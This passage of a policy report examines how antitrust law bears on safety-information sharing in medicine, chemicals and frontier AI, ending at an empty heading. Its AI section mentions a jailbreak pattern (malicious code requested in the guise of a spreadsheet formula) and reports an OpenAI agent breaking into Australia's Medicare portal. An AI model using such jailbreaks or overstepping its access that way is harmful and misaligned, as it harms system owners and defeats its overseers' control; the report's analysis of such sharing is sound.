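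The immunity did not cover the refusals to look after Austin's patients, since these were not part of the review. He lost on those too, because he had shown harm to himself but not to competition. Throughout the suspension he could operate at another hospital nearby, whereas Patrick had no other hospital in Astoria. The court contrasted Austin with an eye surgeon who claimed to charge less than his competitors, so his removal might have let them raise prices. Many excluded doctors would struggle to win an antitrust case even without the Act.

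Lawrence Poliner, a cardiologist in Dallas, initially did much better. In May 1998 he treated a patient for a heart attack and missed a completely blocked artery. The hospital was already looking into his care of other patients. James Knochel, who ran the department, asked him to stop performing certain heart procedures while colleagues investigated, threatened to suspend him if he refused, and denied him time to consult a lawyer. Six cardiologists then reviewed 44 of his cases and judged the care substandard in more than half. The hospital suspended his privileges to perform those procedures in June and restored them in November, on condition that another doctor check his work.

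Poliner sued, arguing that the dominant cardiology groups saw his solo practice as a threat. The trial judge ruled that the June suspension was immune, and the antitrust claims did not reach the jury. The jurors considered claims such as defamation and breach of contract, and only over the restrictions that preceded the suspension, which lasted less than 29 days. They did not hear what the six cardiologists had concluded. The jurors found that the defendants had acted maliciously, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. They awarded more than $360 million, although Poliner's evidence of lost income came to about $10,000.

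Poliner chose to collect on the defamation claim, for which the jury had awarded about $90 million. The judge cut this to $22.5 million, and interest brought the total to about $33 million. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, threw out the entire award in *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems* (2008). It held that the Act protected the early restrictions as well, even if the hospital broke its own rules when it imposed them.

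### Does the Act protect reviewers who act in bad faith?

The main complaint about the Act is that it can protect a competitor with a selfish motive. Both appeals courts accepted this consequence. The Fifth Circuit wrote that "the good or bad faith of the reviewers is irrelevant", although it also doubted that Poliner had proved an anticompetitive motive.

Congress had considered a good-faith test, but a House committee replaced it with "reasonable belief" because it feared that courts would look only at the reviewers' state of mind. The new test is stricter for honest but careless reviewers, who can lose the immunity by failing to check the facts, and more lenient towards malicious reviewers who can find a real mistake in a competitor's work. Such mistakes may be easy to find, since most surgeons with a long career have made some.

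Judge Harry Pregerson made this objection in his dissent in Austin's case, arguing that evidence of bias should help a court decide whether the reviewers' belief was reasonable. The hospital had relied on 103 alleged failures, but the impartial panel confirmed only one case of substandard care and found that the other neurosurgeons could not monitor Austin objectively. Pregerson also noted that Congress had worried about reviewers using the immunity to hide anticompetitive conduct.

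The Fifth Circuit replied that the immunity would be a "hollow shield" if doctors could defeat it by finding experts who disagreed with the reviewers. Few doctors would judge a colleague if a jury might decide years later that the judgment was wrong. The court acknowledged that the Act could be harsh on individuals, but said Congress had accepted this to protect patients. It added that a doctor could still ask for an injunction.

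This reply is more convincing in Poliner's case than in Austin's. Poliner admitted in the patient's chart that he had missed the artery, and two colleagues had seen the blockage. In Austin's case, much of the evidence came from competitors, and the impartial reviewers rejected most of it. An injunction would also have done little for Austin. It can return a doctor to the operating theatre, but Austin was back at work before he sued, and an injunction does not compensate a doctor for lost months or win back patients who have gone elsewhere.

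It is unclear whether the Act would have protected the doctors in Astoria. They could have pointed to the unattended patient as a reasonable basis for concern, and the jury's finding about their motives would have been irrelevant. But Patrick might have shown that the procedure was unfair, because the doctors had refused to answer questions about bias and a partner in the rival clinic had led the hearing.

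There seems to be no reliable count of how often doctors win lawsuits over peer review, but Law Journal Newsletters (2008) reports that these suits "often prove futile". Juries have sometimes been more sympathetic to doctors than appeals courts. In *Bryan v Holmes*, a jury awarded a doctor nearly $4.2 million because a Florida hospital had broken its own rules in revoking his privileges, but an appeals court held that the Act protected the hospital from paying. Published decisions are an incomplete guide because they leave out private settlements and doctors who never sued.

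Doctors have overcome the immunity in some cases. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Denver upheld a jury's finding that reviewers in New Mexico, who had judged a family doctor's work on only two patients' charts, had not made a reasonable effort to obtain the facts. In 2001 Nevada's Supreme Court denied immunity to a hospital that had removed a psychiatrist for reporting its failings to outside agencies. Courts do sometimes enforce the conditions, then, but a doctor is much more likely to win by proving a careless investigation than by challenging the reviewers' motives.

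### Judging a named rival and pooling anonymous reports

Suppose a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient because two nurses counted the sponges differently. The hospital sends a report without names to an organization that collects reports of such errors, and other hospitals change how they count. The surgeon keeps operating, so no other surgeon gains a patient. Congress gave such reports separate confidentiality protection in 2005.

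Now suppose a committee of local surgeons reviews the same mistake and ends the surgeon's hospital privileges. The surgeon's patients must go to someone else, perhaps to committee members. The surgeon knows who made the decision, can calculate the lost income, and has a strong reason to sue for three times that amount. UNLV's *Medical Staff Boycotts*, a chapter of a law school casebook, therefore treats disputes over hospital privileges as possible group boycotts.

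Removing names cannot reduce a peer review committee's antitrust risk, because the hospital has to know whose privileges to end. If an anonymous report described a sponge left in a patient, people in a small town might guess who left it there, but the report would not give a competing surgeon the power to stop that person from operating.

Unlike the utilities that founded INPO, the Astoria doctors could gain customers by excluding a competitor, and they controlled enough of the hospital's staff to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic also each judged a named competitor in their joint tests, but neither could keep the other's models off the market. If AI labs set up a panel with the power to block a competitor's release, its members would be in much the same position as the Astoria Clinic's partners. The 1986 Act would not protect the panel's members, because it covers only reviews of doctors and dentists,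 so they would need one of the exemptions proposed for AI for similar protection.

The panel could leave the decision to outsiders, as the Act's model hearing does, but those outsiders would need to check the labs' technical evidence themselves. In Santa Barbara, Austin's competitors had helped build the case against him, and the hospital had suspended him, before the impartial panel became involved.

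## What do patient safety organizations protect?

The 1986 Act protected doctors from paying damages for judging a colleague, but it did not keep their records out of court. According to The Federal Lawyer (2013), Congress could have created a privilege, or right to withhold peer review records from legal proceedings, and some courts concluded that it had chosen not to. A hospital that wrote a frank account of a fatal mistake therefore risked having to give it to the family's lawyer, unless state law protected the document.

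The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a federal privilege for reports of errors that hospitals and other providers send to a patient safety organization. The organization collects the reports, looks for causes and advises its members. *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine's 1999 study of medical errors, had called for a national reporting system. The Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), the rule that put the Act into effect, describes the programme as voluntary. The Act gives providers strong confidentiality protection but no antitrust immunity.

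### One overdose, from the ward to the national database

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner because two strengths of the drug come in similar vials. The patient bleeds but recovers. The nurse notes the dose and the treatment in the patient's medical record, then files an incident report in the system where the hospital gathers material for its patient safety organization. A pharmacist adds an analysis of how the mix-up happened.

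Under the U.S. Code's *Patient Safety Improvement* (2012), the incident report and the analysis are "patient safety work product" if the hospital prepared them for the patient safety organization and sends them to it. A patient suing the hospital cannot subpoena them, a journalist cannot get them through the Freedom of Information Act, and a state licensing board cannot use them to discipline the nurse. The hospital may not punish the nurse for reporting in good faith.

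Medical records, bills, discharge papers and anything else the hospital keeps separately have no such protection. The hospital cannot make these documents privileged by sending copies to the organization. The patient's lawyer can therefore use the medical record to prove the overdose, but cannot read the hospital's own explanation of it.

The privilege has a few exceptions. A judge may release a report for a criminal case after reviewing it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and has no reasonably available substitute. A hospital may also release a report if every provider identified in it agrees. The Act set a penalty of up to $10,000 for anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses a report that identifies a provider, a patient or the person who filed it.

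The organization compares the overdose with reports from its other members. If several hospitals have confused the same vials, it can advise all of them to store the two strengths apart. Many organizations also show each hospital how its record compares with its peers', and some hold "safe tables", confidential meetings where staff from different hospitals discuss what went wrong.

The report may then go to the Network of Patient Safety Databases, which the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) runs. The database accepts only reports in AHRQ's Common Formats, standard definitions and fields that let analysts count the same kind of error the same way everywhere. An organization that doesn't use these formats must translate its report into them. A contractor then removes the details that would identify the patient, the nurse or the hospital before AHRQ's officials see the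 report, and AHRQ publishes national trends from what remains.

### How state courts narrowed the privilege

Many states require hospitals to keep or file records of serious errors. If a hospital puts such a record only into the system for its patient safety organization, it can argue that the federal privilege covers the record. A patient can reply that the hospital is using the Act to hide a document that state law requires.

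*Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a review by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), describes how courts have divided over the privilege. An Illinois appeals court held in 2012 that a pharmacy's incident reports were privileged. Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that reports a hospital created to comply with state law were not privileged, and Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2017. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the Kentucky and Florida decisions.

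A second Kentucky ruling, in 2016, clarified that documents a hospital collects or writes solely for its patient safety organization are privileged, but that storing information in the protected system does not excuse the hospital from reporting to the government. The federal health department took much the same view in guidance that year. If state law required a report of the blood thinner overdose, the patient might obtain that report but not the pharmacist's separate analysis.

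This is a sensible limit, since hospitals could otherwise use a voluntary programme to escape compulsory reporting. But it means a hospital may have to write up the same error twice, and its lawyers must decide in advance which document serves which purpose. In the inspector general's survey, 57 percent of the hospitals that worked with a patient safety organization said it was hard to determine what the Act protected.

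### Why hospitals did not need antitrust immunity

The 2005 Act does not mention antitrust law, so hospitals that agreed on prices at a safe table would be as liable as if they had done so anywhere else.

The privilege could still affect an antitrust case, because it applies to all civil lawsuits. A plaintiff could demand a utility's copies of INPO's reports or an airline's copies of its ASIAS data, but not a hospital's privileged error reports. But the privilege probably wouldn't cover evidence of price fixing, such as a price list, which exists separately from the safety system and does nothing to improve care. In a criminal case, a judge could also release a privileged document that contained evidence of the crime.

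Confidentiality was enough because hospitals mainly feared malpractice suits. An injured patient could use a hospital's written account of its own mistake to sue it. Among hospitals that worked with a patient safety organization, 83 percent told the inspector general that the legal protections were very important in their decision to join. A later review by the same office, HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), drew partly on interviews with hospitals, patient safety organizations and outside experts. It reports fears of lawsuits, hackers and punishment by the government, but does not mention antitrust.

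An antitrust plaintiff would find little to use in the reports themselves. A hospital that reads how a competitor confused two vials doesn't learn what that competitor charges insurers for surgery. The hospital might gain commercially by advertising its rival's mistake, but the Act forbids that. A report could be more sensitive if it blamed an error on a shortage of nurses and included what the hospital planned to pay to recruit more. That pay figure, like the chlorine maker's restart date, could be removed without weakening the lesson.

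Patient safety organizations also have little power to exclude anyone. There were 108 of them in 2023, including consultancies and groups run by healthcare providers, so a hospital that one organization turned away could try another. Many hospitals belong to none and still keep their licences and patients, whereas a surgeon who loses hospital privileges may have nowhere to operate.

The hospitals' secrecy is also easier to defend than the Indiana dentists' agreement to withhold X-rays from insurers. Congress, rather than competing hospitals, made the error reports confidential, and it left the underlying medical records available.

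The Act also bars health insurers from running patient safety organizations. It gives no reason, but an insurer could use hospitals' confidential error reports when negotiating prices with them, so hospitals would have little incentive to report candidly.

### The antitrust guidance of 1996

The antitrust agencies had given hospitals some reassurance even before the 2005 Act. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996) set out how the agencies would treat nine kinds of cooperation, from mergers to joint purchasing. Two of the nine dealt with information relevant to a safety pool.

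Statement 4 covered medical data that competing providers jointly gave to insurers and other purchasers. The agencies said they would not challenge this, except in extraordinary circumstances, if the data could help purchasers judge the type, quality or efficiency of treatment. For example, a medical society could collect its members' results from an operation and show them to an insurer that was refusing to cover the procedure. Statement 4 also protected "suggested practice parameters", or recommended ways of treating patients. A patient safety organization's advice on storing blood thinners closely resembles such a recommendation.

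The protection did not cover attempts to pressure insurers. Providers could not threaten to boycott an insurer that ignored their advice, and the agencies said that jointly refusing to supply X-rays would break the law.

Statement 4 did not directly cover hospitals that exchange error reports with one another. Statement 6 covered exchanges between competitors, but only surveys of prices and pay. It was one source of the safety-zone conditions on the age and pooling of data. Hospitals could reasonably infer that agencies that tolerated comparisons of old salary data under these conditions would be unlikely to object to comparisons of overdoses.

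Both agencies withdrew these statements in 2023. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements* called them "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing". The Federal Trade Commission said it withdrew them because companies had used the protection for surveys in industries the agencies never had in mind, including to share sensitive information about pay. The law firm Faegre Drinker's bulletin *FTC Joins DOJ and Withdraws Policy Statements Governing Information Exchanges* (2023) confirms that businesses in many industries had relied on the statements.

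Neither agency criticised the sharing of medical results, but both withdrew Statement 4 along with the other statements. Patient safety organizations probably lost less than companies that ran salary surveys. The statements had never bound the courts, and the privilege for error reports comes from an act of Congress, which the agencies cannot withdraw.

### Do hospitals use the programme, and does it help?

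For the 2019 review, the inspector general surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals, of which 474 replied. Fifty-nine percent of hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 97 percent found it valuable and 80 percent said its advice had helped prevent further errors. One hospital learned from its organization that a medical device was malfunctioning, found the device on its wards and fixed the problem. A doctor called the safe tables "priceless", and one organization said its membership had quadrupled since it introduced them. That organization had found that providers who hesitate to submit a written report will still talk in a protected meeting.

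These are the opinions of hospitals that chose to take part, and they do not measure harm. Sixty-three percent of the hospitals believed that the advice had produced a measurable improvement, but the inspector general did not check this independently. Nearly all hospitals outside the programme said that it duplicated other safety work, and almost three-quarters cited uncertainty about the legal protections.

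The national database has done much worse than the individual organizations. AHRQ opened the database's public website in June 2019, fourteen years after Congress passed the Act. By then 18 organizations had contributed, and three of them had supplied 87 percent of the records. In 2022 the database received 200,110 reports, while one organization told the inspector general that it collects 500,000 a year.

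The Common Formats are one reason. In the 2019 survey, 31 of 74 organizations neither accepted reports in these formats nor translated them. The formats also fit some errors badly. One organization that worked with specialty hospitals said a rehabilitation hospital would want to know whether a patient fell during physical therapy, which the formats did not capture. Another said that up to 80 percent of its reports went into the category "other".

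Another reason is that some hospitals feared the health department, which pays them for treating Medicare patients, would see their reports in the database and penalise them. AHRQ's contractor removes the names to prevent this, but hospitals have to trust that this works. The inspector general suggested a federated system, in which each organization runs the same query on its own records and sends in only the result. AHRQ agreed connecting databases in this way could be useful but said it lacked the money.

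Hospitals also fail to notice many of their own errors, and they cannot share what they have not recorded. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospital reporting systems missed about half of the cases in which care had harmed a patient. The inspector general found such harm among 27 percent of hospitalised Medicare patients in 2008 and 25 percent in 2018. These figures show that two decades of legal protection have not produced the national improvement Congress wanted, but not that the organizations failed, because nobody knows what the rate would have been without them.

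The privilege may have done some harm. Experts at one patient safety group told the inspector general that hospitals might be reporting errors to their patient safety organizations solely to avoid disclosing them to patients and families. The 2025 review did not establish whether this happens.

### The agency behind the programme

AHRQ certifies patient safety organizations, renews their listings every three years and can remove those that break the rules, but it cannot make them contribute to the database. The agency's future has been uncertain since March 2025, when the health department announced it would merge AHRQ into a new Office of Strategy.

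Congress gave the agency $345 million for the 2026 fiscal year. *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency Devoted to the Safety* (Allen, 2026) reported in late July that the agency had spent less than $15 million of this on grants and had issued no new grant for more than a year. From 15 July it sent termination notices for at least 150 research and training grants, some of them for patient safety work, according to *The Research Was Working. Then AHRQ Funding Stopped* (2026), a bulletin from AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers. A proposal announced on 25 September would cut the agency's funding by $27.7 million, and *Proposed AHRQ Cut Raises Questions About Infection Prevention Research and Support* (Martonicz, 2026) examines the possible effects. In October, AcademyHealth's *Unanswered Questions Remain About AHRQ Funding and Grantmaking* (2026) described growing doubts that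 the agency still had enough staff to do its work.

Patient safety organizations receive no federal funding for this work, so they can keep collecting reports while AHRQ shrinks. But they depend on AHRQ for their legal status, because the privilege covers only reports made to a listed organization. If the government revokes a listing, the Act continues to protect the reports the organization already holds and any that arrive within 30 days. After that, its members would have to find another listed organization before their new reports could be privileged.

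## What do antitrust rules for safety meetings require?

Most safety bodies have no statute like the one that protects hospitals' error reports, so they depend on written rules about what members may discuss at meetings. Lawyers write these rules to keep engineers from drifting into commercial subjects and to provide evidence that the discussion stayed on safety.

### The common rules and their reasons

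The European Process Safety Centre (EPSC) has one of the shortest policies. Its members agree to meet only to exchange information that improves process safety, and they may not share sensitive information about the rest of their business. CCPS is subject to the rules of its parent society, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, whose *Antitrust Guidelines* (2017) bar members from discussing prices, limits on production, or ways to stop a company from buying and selling freely.

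Trade associations tend to have more detailed rules, perhaps because commercial subjects come up more easily at their meetings. These associations include the American Chemistry Council, the Chlorine Institute, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), and the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, whose guidelines include unusually full explanations (NEMA, 2012).

| Body | Agenda and minutes | Supervision | Talk outside the meeting |
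|---|---|---|---|
| EPSC | Both required | Members report suspicions to the chairman | Covers informal talk |
| AIChE | Not mentioned | Lawyer must be present for any talk of costs | Covers all the society's activities |
| American Chemistry Council | Both required, with a lawyer's approval | Staff member attends every meeting | Covers social gatherings |
| Chlorine Institute | Lawyer reviews agendas on sensitive subjects | Members consult the lawyer on antitrust questions | Covers social events |
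| IATA | Not mentioned in its rules for events | Lawyer reviews every presentation in advance | Covers breaks and social activities |
| NEMA | Both required | Staff member attends; lawyer reviews minutes | Bans informal sessions after a meeting |

An agenda sent out in advance lets a lawyer remove a legally risky item before anyone discusses it. AIHA's *Antitrust Guidelines*, for workplace health specialists, advise members to meet only when they have something substantive to discuss, and to avoid vague agenda headings such as "marketing practices" that might look suspicious later. The Chlorine Institute tells members not to attend any meeting that has no agenda.

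NEMA explains that minutes matter because they are the only record made at the time and are among the first documents investigators request. It therefore tells members that nothing they say is off the record. EPSC forbids recording without the presenter's permission, which protects companies' technical secrets. The Chlorine Institute's *Antitrust Guidelines for CI Meetings* (2025) forbid members to record, transcribe or take notes with AI tools, but allow the institute's own staff to record a meeting if they announce it. The institute probably wants to avoid a second, unchecked account. But a complete recording would be better evidence than minutes if someone later accused the members of fixing prices.

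A lawyer at the meeting can stop a conversation before it becomes an agreement. According to *Trade Associations*, a guide for antitrust practitioners, counsel's presence also does much to dispel suspicion. Lawyers cannot attend every meeting, so NEMA trains its staff to recognise antitrust problems and tells members to postpone a meeting if no staff member can come. One participant in CCPS's incident database acts as antitrust monitor.

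The ban on side meetings exists because competitors who want to collude will avoid meetings where someone takes minutes. In 2019 Perry's Ice Cream sued the leading American makers of caustic soda, a chemical made together with chlorine. It accused them of meeting secretly during a trade association's annual gathering and deciding there to slow production and manipulate prices, according to Top Class Actions' *Ice cream maker blames caustic soda price increase on anti competitive conspiracy*.

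Most bodies also leave members free to ignore their recommendations. NEMA bars members from agreeing to follow its standards, or even discussing when they will start selling products that meet them. Nuclear utilities apply the same principle when they inspect suppliers together. An officer of the committee that runs these inspections sent its charter and membership agreement to the NRC (Jones, 1990). Each utility had to lead at least two joint audits a year and take part in at least four others, but remained responsible for how it used the results.

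Membership rules should be objective because, as the Chlorine Institute warns, courts have treated an association's decision to reject or expel a company as a possible boycott. The nuclear audit committee admitted only licensed utilities and their service organisations, a test that anyone could check. It excluded suppliers, which is easy to justify because they are the companies being inspected.

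The American Chemistry Council tells company representatives who hear an improper discussion to protest, dissociate themselves from it, and leave if it continues. A company that stays and says nothing may look as if it agreed to what was discussed. The council does not expressly promise to record objections, but it requires minutes that accurately reflect the meeting, so a representative can insist that they include the objection.

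### A meeting about a relief valve

Suppose a relief valve, which should open when the pressure gets too high, sticks shut at one of the four chlorine plants. Nobody is hurt. The four companies arrange a meeting, and the plant's owner proposes six agenda items: the cause, the valve model, how often to inspect such valves, the cost of the repair, the restart date, and a joint refusal to buy from the valve's manufacturer.

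**Companies may discuss the cause.** The engineers can explain that moisture in the chlorine corroded the valve and welded its moving parts together. This tells the other companies what to look for without giving them any information about pricing. If the explanation involves a secret process, EPSC allows the owner to withhold that detail or restrict who sees it.

**The chlorine makers can discuss the valve model if they drop the question of whether members should keep buying it.** They can still discuss failures and test results. The Department of Justice (2000) said it was not inclined to challenge a similar plan from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit whose members wanted to tell one another about security weaknesses in named computer and operating equipment. EPRI promised to invite the manufacturers to respond, to make no recommendation for or against any product,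 and to let each company make its own purchasing decisions. The chlorine makers could likewise invite the valve's manufacturer to explain the failures and propose a repair.

EPRI's promise not to recommend anything was probably stricter than the law requires. In *Consolidated Metal Products Inc v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a manufacturer had developed a cheaper way to make the steel rods that work pumps in oil wells, and the oil companies' association took almost two years to approve the design. The Fifth Circuit held that an association does not break the per se rule by evaluating a product unfavourably if it doesn't force anyone to follow its opinion. The manufacturer also lost under the rule of reason, because it had shown harm to itself but not to competition. It had sold nearly 12 million feet of rods in 1981 without the association's approval.

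The chlorine makers could therefore probably publish a warning that the valve is unsafe in damp chlorine, if independent engineers had checked the evidence and each company remained free to ignore the warning. The Chlorine Institute's rules leave room for this, since their ban on excluding equipment covers only equipment that "may be safely used for the intended purpose".

**The inspection interval is permitted if redrafted.** An agreement that all four companies will inspect their valves every two years, and no more often, would resemble the German car makers' agreement on how far a car should go between refills. The engineers can instead present evidence on how fast the valves corrode and recommend a maximum interval, so that any company can inspect sooner. *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the European Commission's competition department to the car makers, supports this approach. The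 department saw no reason to pursue their joint quality requirements for certain parts, partly because these were minimum standards and each company could demand more.

The companies should also leave out the dates of their next inspections. If a plant must stop production to test its valves, competitors can use those dates to predict when it will have less chlorine to sell. A lawyer who knows little about chlorine might not notice the problem.

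**Sharing the repair cost is forbidden.** The American Chemistry Council bans any exchange of individual companies' costs, and the engineers don't need the figure, just as they didn't for the gasket. AIChE would let members discuss costs with a lawyer present, which might be useful if they wanted to know roughly what a safer design costs to install, but a company can usually get that figure by asking the manufacturer for a quote. EPRI ruled out discussing equipment prices. Buyers who compare what they pay may be tempted to bargain together.

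**Companies may not discuss when a plant will restart**, because one plant can affect the whole market. Argus (2025), a publisher of commodity prices, warned its readers that a late start at Occidental Chemical's new plant near Houston would affect the market for chlorine and caustic soda. The companies can instead discuss which checks a plant should pass before it restarts. IATA lets airlines discuss information it would otherwise ban if that information is already public. Under a rule like that, the plant's owner could mention a restart date it had already announced, but the other engineers would gain nothing from it.

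**The joint refusal to buy is forbidden, and redrafting it would not make it legal.** In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), hotels in Portland, Oregon, helped set up an association to attract conventions. The association asked the hotels' suppliers to contribute one percent of what they earned from sales to the hotels, and the hotels agreed to buy less from suppliers that did not pay. One hotel company appealed against its criminal conviction, arguing that the aim was only to bring visitors to the city. The court held that the aim was irrelevant and that the agreement was illegal per se.

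Even if a court today applied the rule of reason instead, the chlorine makers could not use safety as a defence, just as the engineers' society could not. But any one of them may stop buying the valve after reading the test results. If all four do so separately, the results give each its own reason, just as each airline has its own reasons not to advertise safety. An email asking whether the others will also drop the supplier could destroy the defence that they acted independently.

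### What a protocol cannot do

Good meeting rules can't make an unlawful agreement lawful. The engineers' society lost its case even though it had published its ban on competitive bidding in its code of ethics. If the four chlorine makers had followed their agenda, with a lawyer present and full minutes, and then agreed to boycott the valve's manufacturer, the agreement would still have been unlawful, and the minutes would have recorded it.

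Rules also don't protect a company that fails to enforce them. The hotel company in Portland had a policy of choosing suppliers on price, quality and service, and its local managers had twice told the purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. He threatened a supplier anyway because he was angry with its representative. The Ninth Circuit held the company responsible because it had not done enough to enforce its instructions, given the obvious risk. A chemical company could likewise be held responsible if its engineer broke the rules by discussing restart dates over dinner.

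Companies can come under antitrust suspicion even when their association does safety work. The Department of Justice once obtained a judgment that barred a producer of chlorine and caustic soda from all activities of the Chlorine Institute's Advisory Committee. According to Greenberg Traurig, private plaintiffs still use membership of an association as circumstantial evidence of collusion. The firm advises companies to write down at the start how their cooperation will benefit competition, a record that helps show their purpose.

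A statute can give companies more protection than a meeting protocol can. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026), which concerns a federal nuclear fuel consortium, explains that companies acting within an approved agreement have a defence to antitrust claims. To allow this, the department had to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. A company that has only followed a meeting protocol must still persuade a court that its conduct was lawful.

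### When caution gets in the way of safety

Overcautious rules can make a safety meeting useless, but no study appears to have measured how often this happens. Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* describes a recommendation to change any laws that make it harder for offshore operators and their contractors to share information, but it does not single out antitrust law. EPRI's request is better evidence of caution, because its members sought the Justice Department's assurance before discussing security weaknesses, even though they did not intend to discuss prices or production plans.

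The wording of some rules could also discourage useful discussion. AIChE bars participants from exchanging information about "customers or suppliers". The rule is presumably meant to stop companies from dividing up the market, but a cautious chairman might think it forbids naming the company that made the faulty valve. The other three producers would then hear that a valve had stuck without learning whether their own valves came from the same manufacturer.

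The Chlorine Institute tells committees to postpone any discussion that raises antitrust questions until a lawyer has reviewed it. This is sensible for a new standard, which can wait a month, but after a valve failure, other plants may be relying on the same valve model in the meantime. The institute could shorten the delay by having a lawyer approve a standard incident report form in advance, with space for the valve model and the cause of the failure but not for the repair cost or restart date.

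## Which of these protective conditions do frontier AI labs have?

Frontier AI labs share some safety information, but they have fewer protective conditions than any of the four older industries. No public body licenses their models or sets their prices, no statute gives them antitrust immunity for safety work, and the main organisation that handles their reports is an association of competitors.

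| Industry | Licensing or price regulator | Government participation | Neutral custodian | Confidentiality by statute | Express immunity | Weak rivalry | Shared reputation | Agreed measures of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Licensing; prices too at first | NRC reads reports, has no seat | Partly: own staff, but utilities dominate the board | For copies the NRC holds | None | Yes, until states opened their markets | Strong | Yes |
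| Aviation | Licensing; no control of fares since 1978 | FAA co-chairs | Yes: MITRE | For data the FAA holds | None for safety work | No, but little rivalry over safety | Partial | Yes |
| Chemicals | Safety rules only | EPA official on an advisory board | Yes: an engineering society | None | None | No | Strong | Partly: common database fields |
| Healthcare | Licensing | AHRQ lists the organizations and runs a database | For error reports, not peer review | Strong for error reports | Partial, for peer review | No | Little evidence | Partly: Common Formats, unevenly used |
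| Frontier AI | None | Voluntary testing, no seat in the pool | No: a forum of rivals | For some reports to government | None | No | Partial | One early scale, for hacking jailbreaks |

Sharing can be lawful even when one of these conditions is missing. Chemical companies compete on price and have no antitrust immunity, yet they have worked together on accident prevention for four decades. But the fewer of these conditions the labs have, the more the legality of their sharing depends on what they share and how.

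### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum has put more than $10 million into research on AI security and evaluation, according to its executive director's written statement to a House subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026).

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and threats, such as attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. It also covers "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or act without human direction. The forum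 spent about a year defining this scope with the members' lawyers and technical experts. Sharing is voluntary and open only to members.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that by February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. The forum did not say how many reports members had filed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had found that the details of how members used the agreement were unclear. By contrast, INPO and ASIAS have published counts of the records they receive, so outsiders can at least tell that companies are contributing.

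A jailbreak report carries about as little antitrust risk as the chlorine maker's report on its gasket. Suppose a lab discovers that its model will write malicious software if the request looks like a spreadsheet formula. It sends the wording to the other members, who test and repair their own models without anyone learning about prices or release dates.

Reports on dangerous capabilities are more sensitive. A lab that warns its competitors that an unreleased model is far better at finding flaws in software also tells them how strong its next product will be. The forum cannot delete that information the way a chemical company can delete a restart date, because the capability is what the lab is warning about. Offshore oil companies have the same difficulty when they share the geology of a well that has blown out. The forum could still leave out the model's release date and price, and share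 the test that revealed the capability instead of the full results.

The agreement is better suited to attacks than to accidents. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, for example, no outsider had attacked the model. The forum's reference to models acting on their own may cover such an event, but there is no public evidence that members report them.

The forum also leaves out part of the industry. Neither SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk leads, nor any start-up is a member, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The forum plans to try sharing with outside companies, beginning with other frontier labs. This would spread warnings further and weaken any claim that six large companies were keeping something valuable from their smaller competitors.

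In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he cited the airline industry as a precedent. The comparison is too favourable to the labs, because the FAA co-chairs the airlines' safety team and an outside organisation holds the airlines' data.

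### Why a forum of rivals is not MITRE

Like INPO, the forum has its own staff, who can take a report from one lab and pass on only what the others need. But it has the tax status of a trade association, although Meserole notes that it has a policy against lobbying. Some members own parts of others. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

MITRE has no reason to favour any airline, and it gives the airlines only averages and findings. The forum's members exchange working material, such as the jailbreaks themselves, and no official has to approve the exchange. CCPS is closer to industry than MITRE, but it belongs to an engineering society, and many of its members don't compete with one another. The forum has only six members, so de-identification would do little, because engineers may recognise a competitor's model from how it answers.

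This lack of independence matters little while members only share jailbreaks, because they don't have to judge each other's safeguards. It would matter much more if the forum declared one company's safeguards inadequate, because that company's competitors would have written the judgment. In the Hydrolevel case, a vice president of its competitor McDonnell & Miller helped write the ASME letter that ruined the company.

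Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body that would come closer to judging. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch the body, a standards organisation without government oversight, by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

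The resemblance is limited. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) credits FINRA's legal structure with letting it coordinate rival firms without antitrust liability. Brokerage firms must join FINRA to trade securities, a federal agency approves its rules, and anyone it punishes can appeal to that agency and then to a court. Thomas wants Congress to give the Frontier Model Forum a similar position, because the Forum now lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. A standards body that three labs set up by themselves would lack them too, and a fourth lab that it punished could accuse the three of organising a boycott.

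### Testing without supervision

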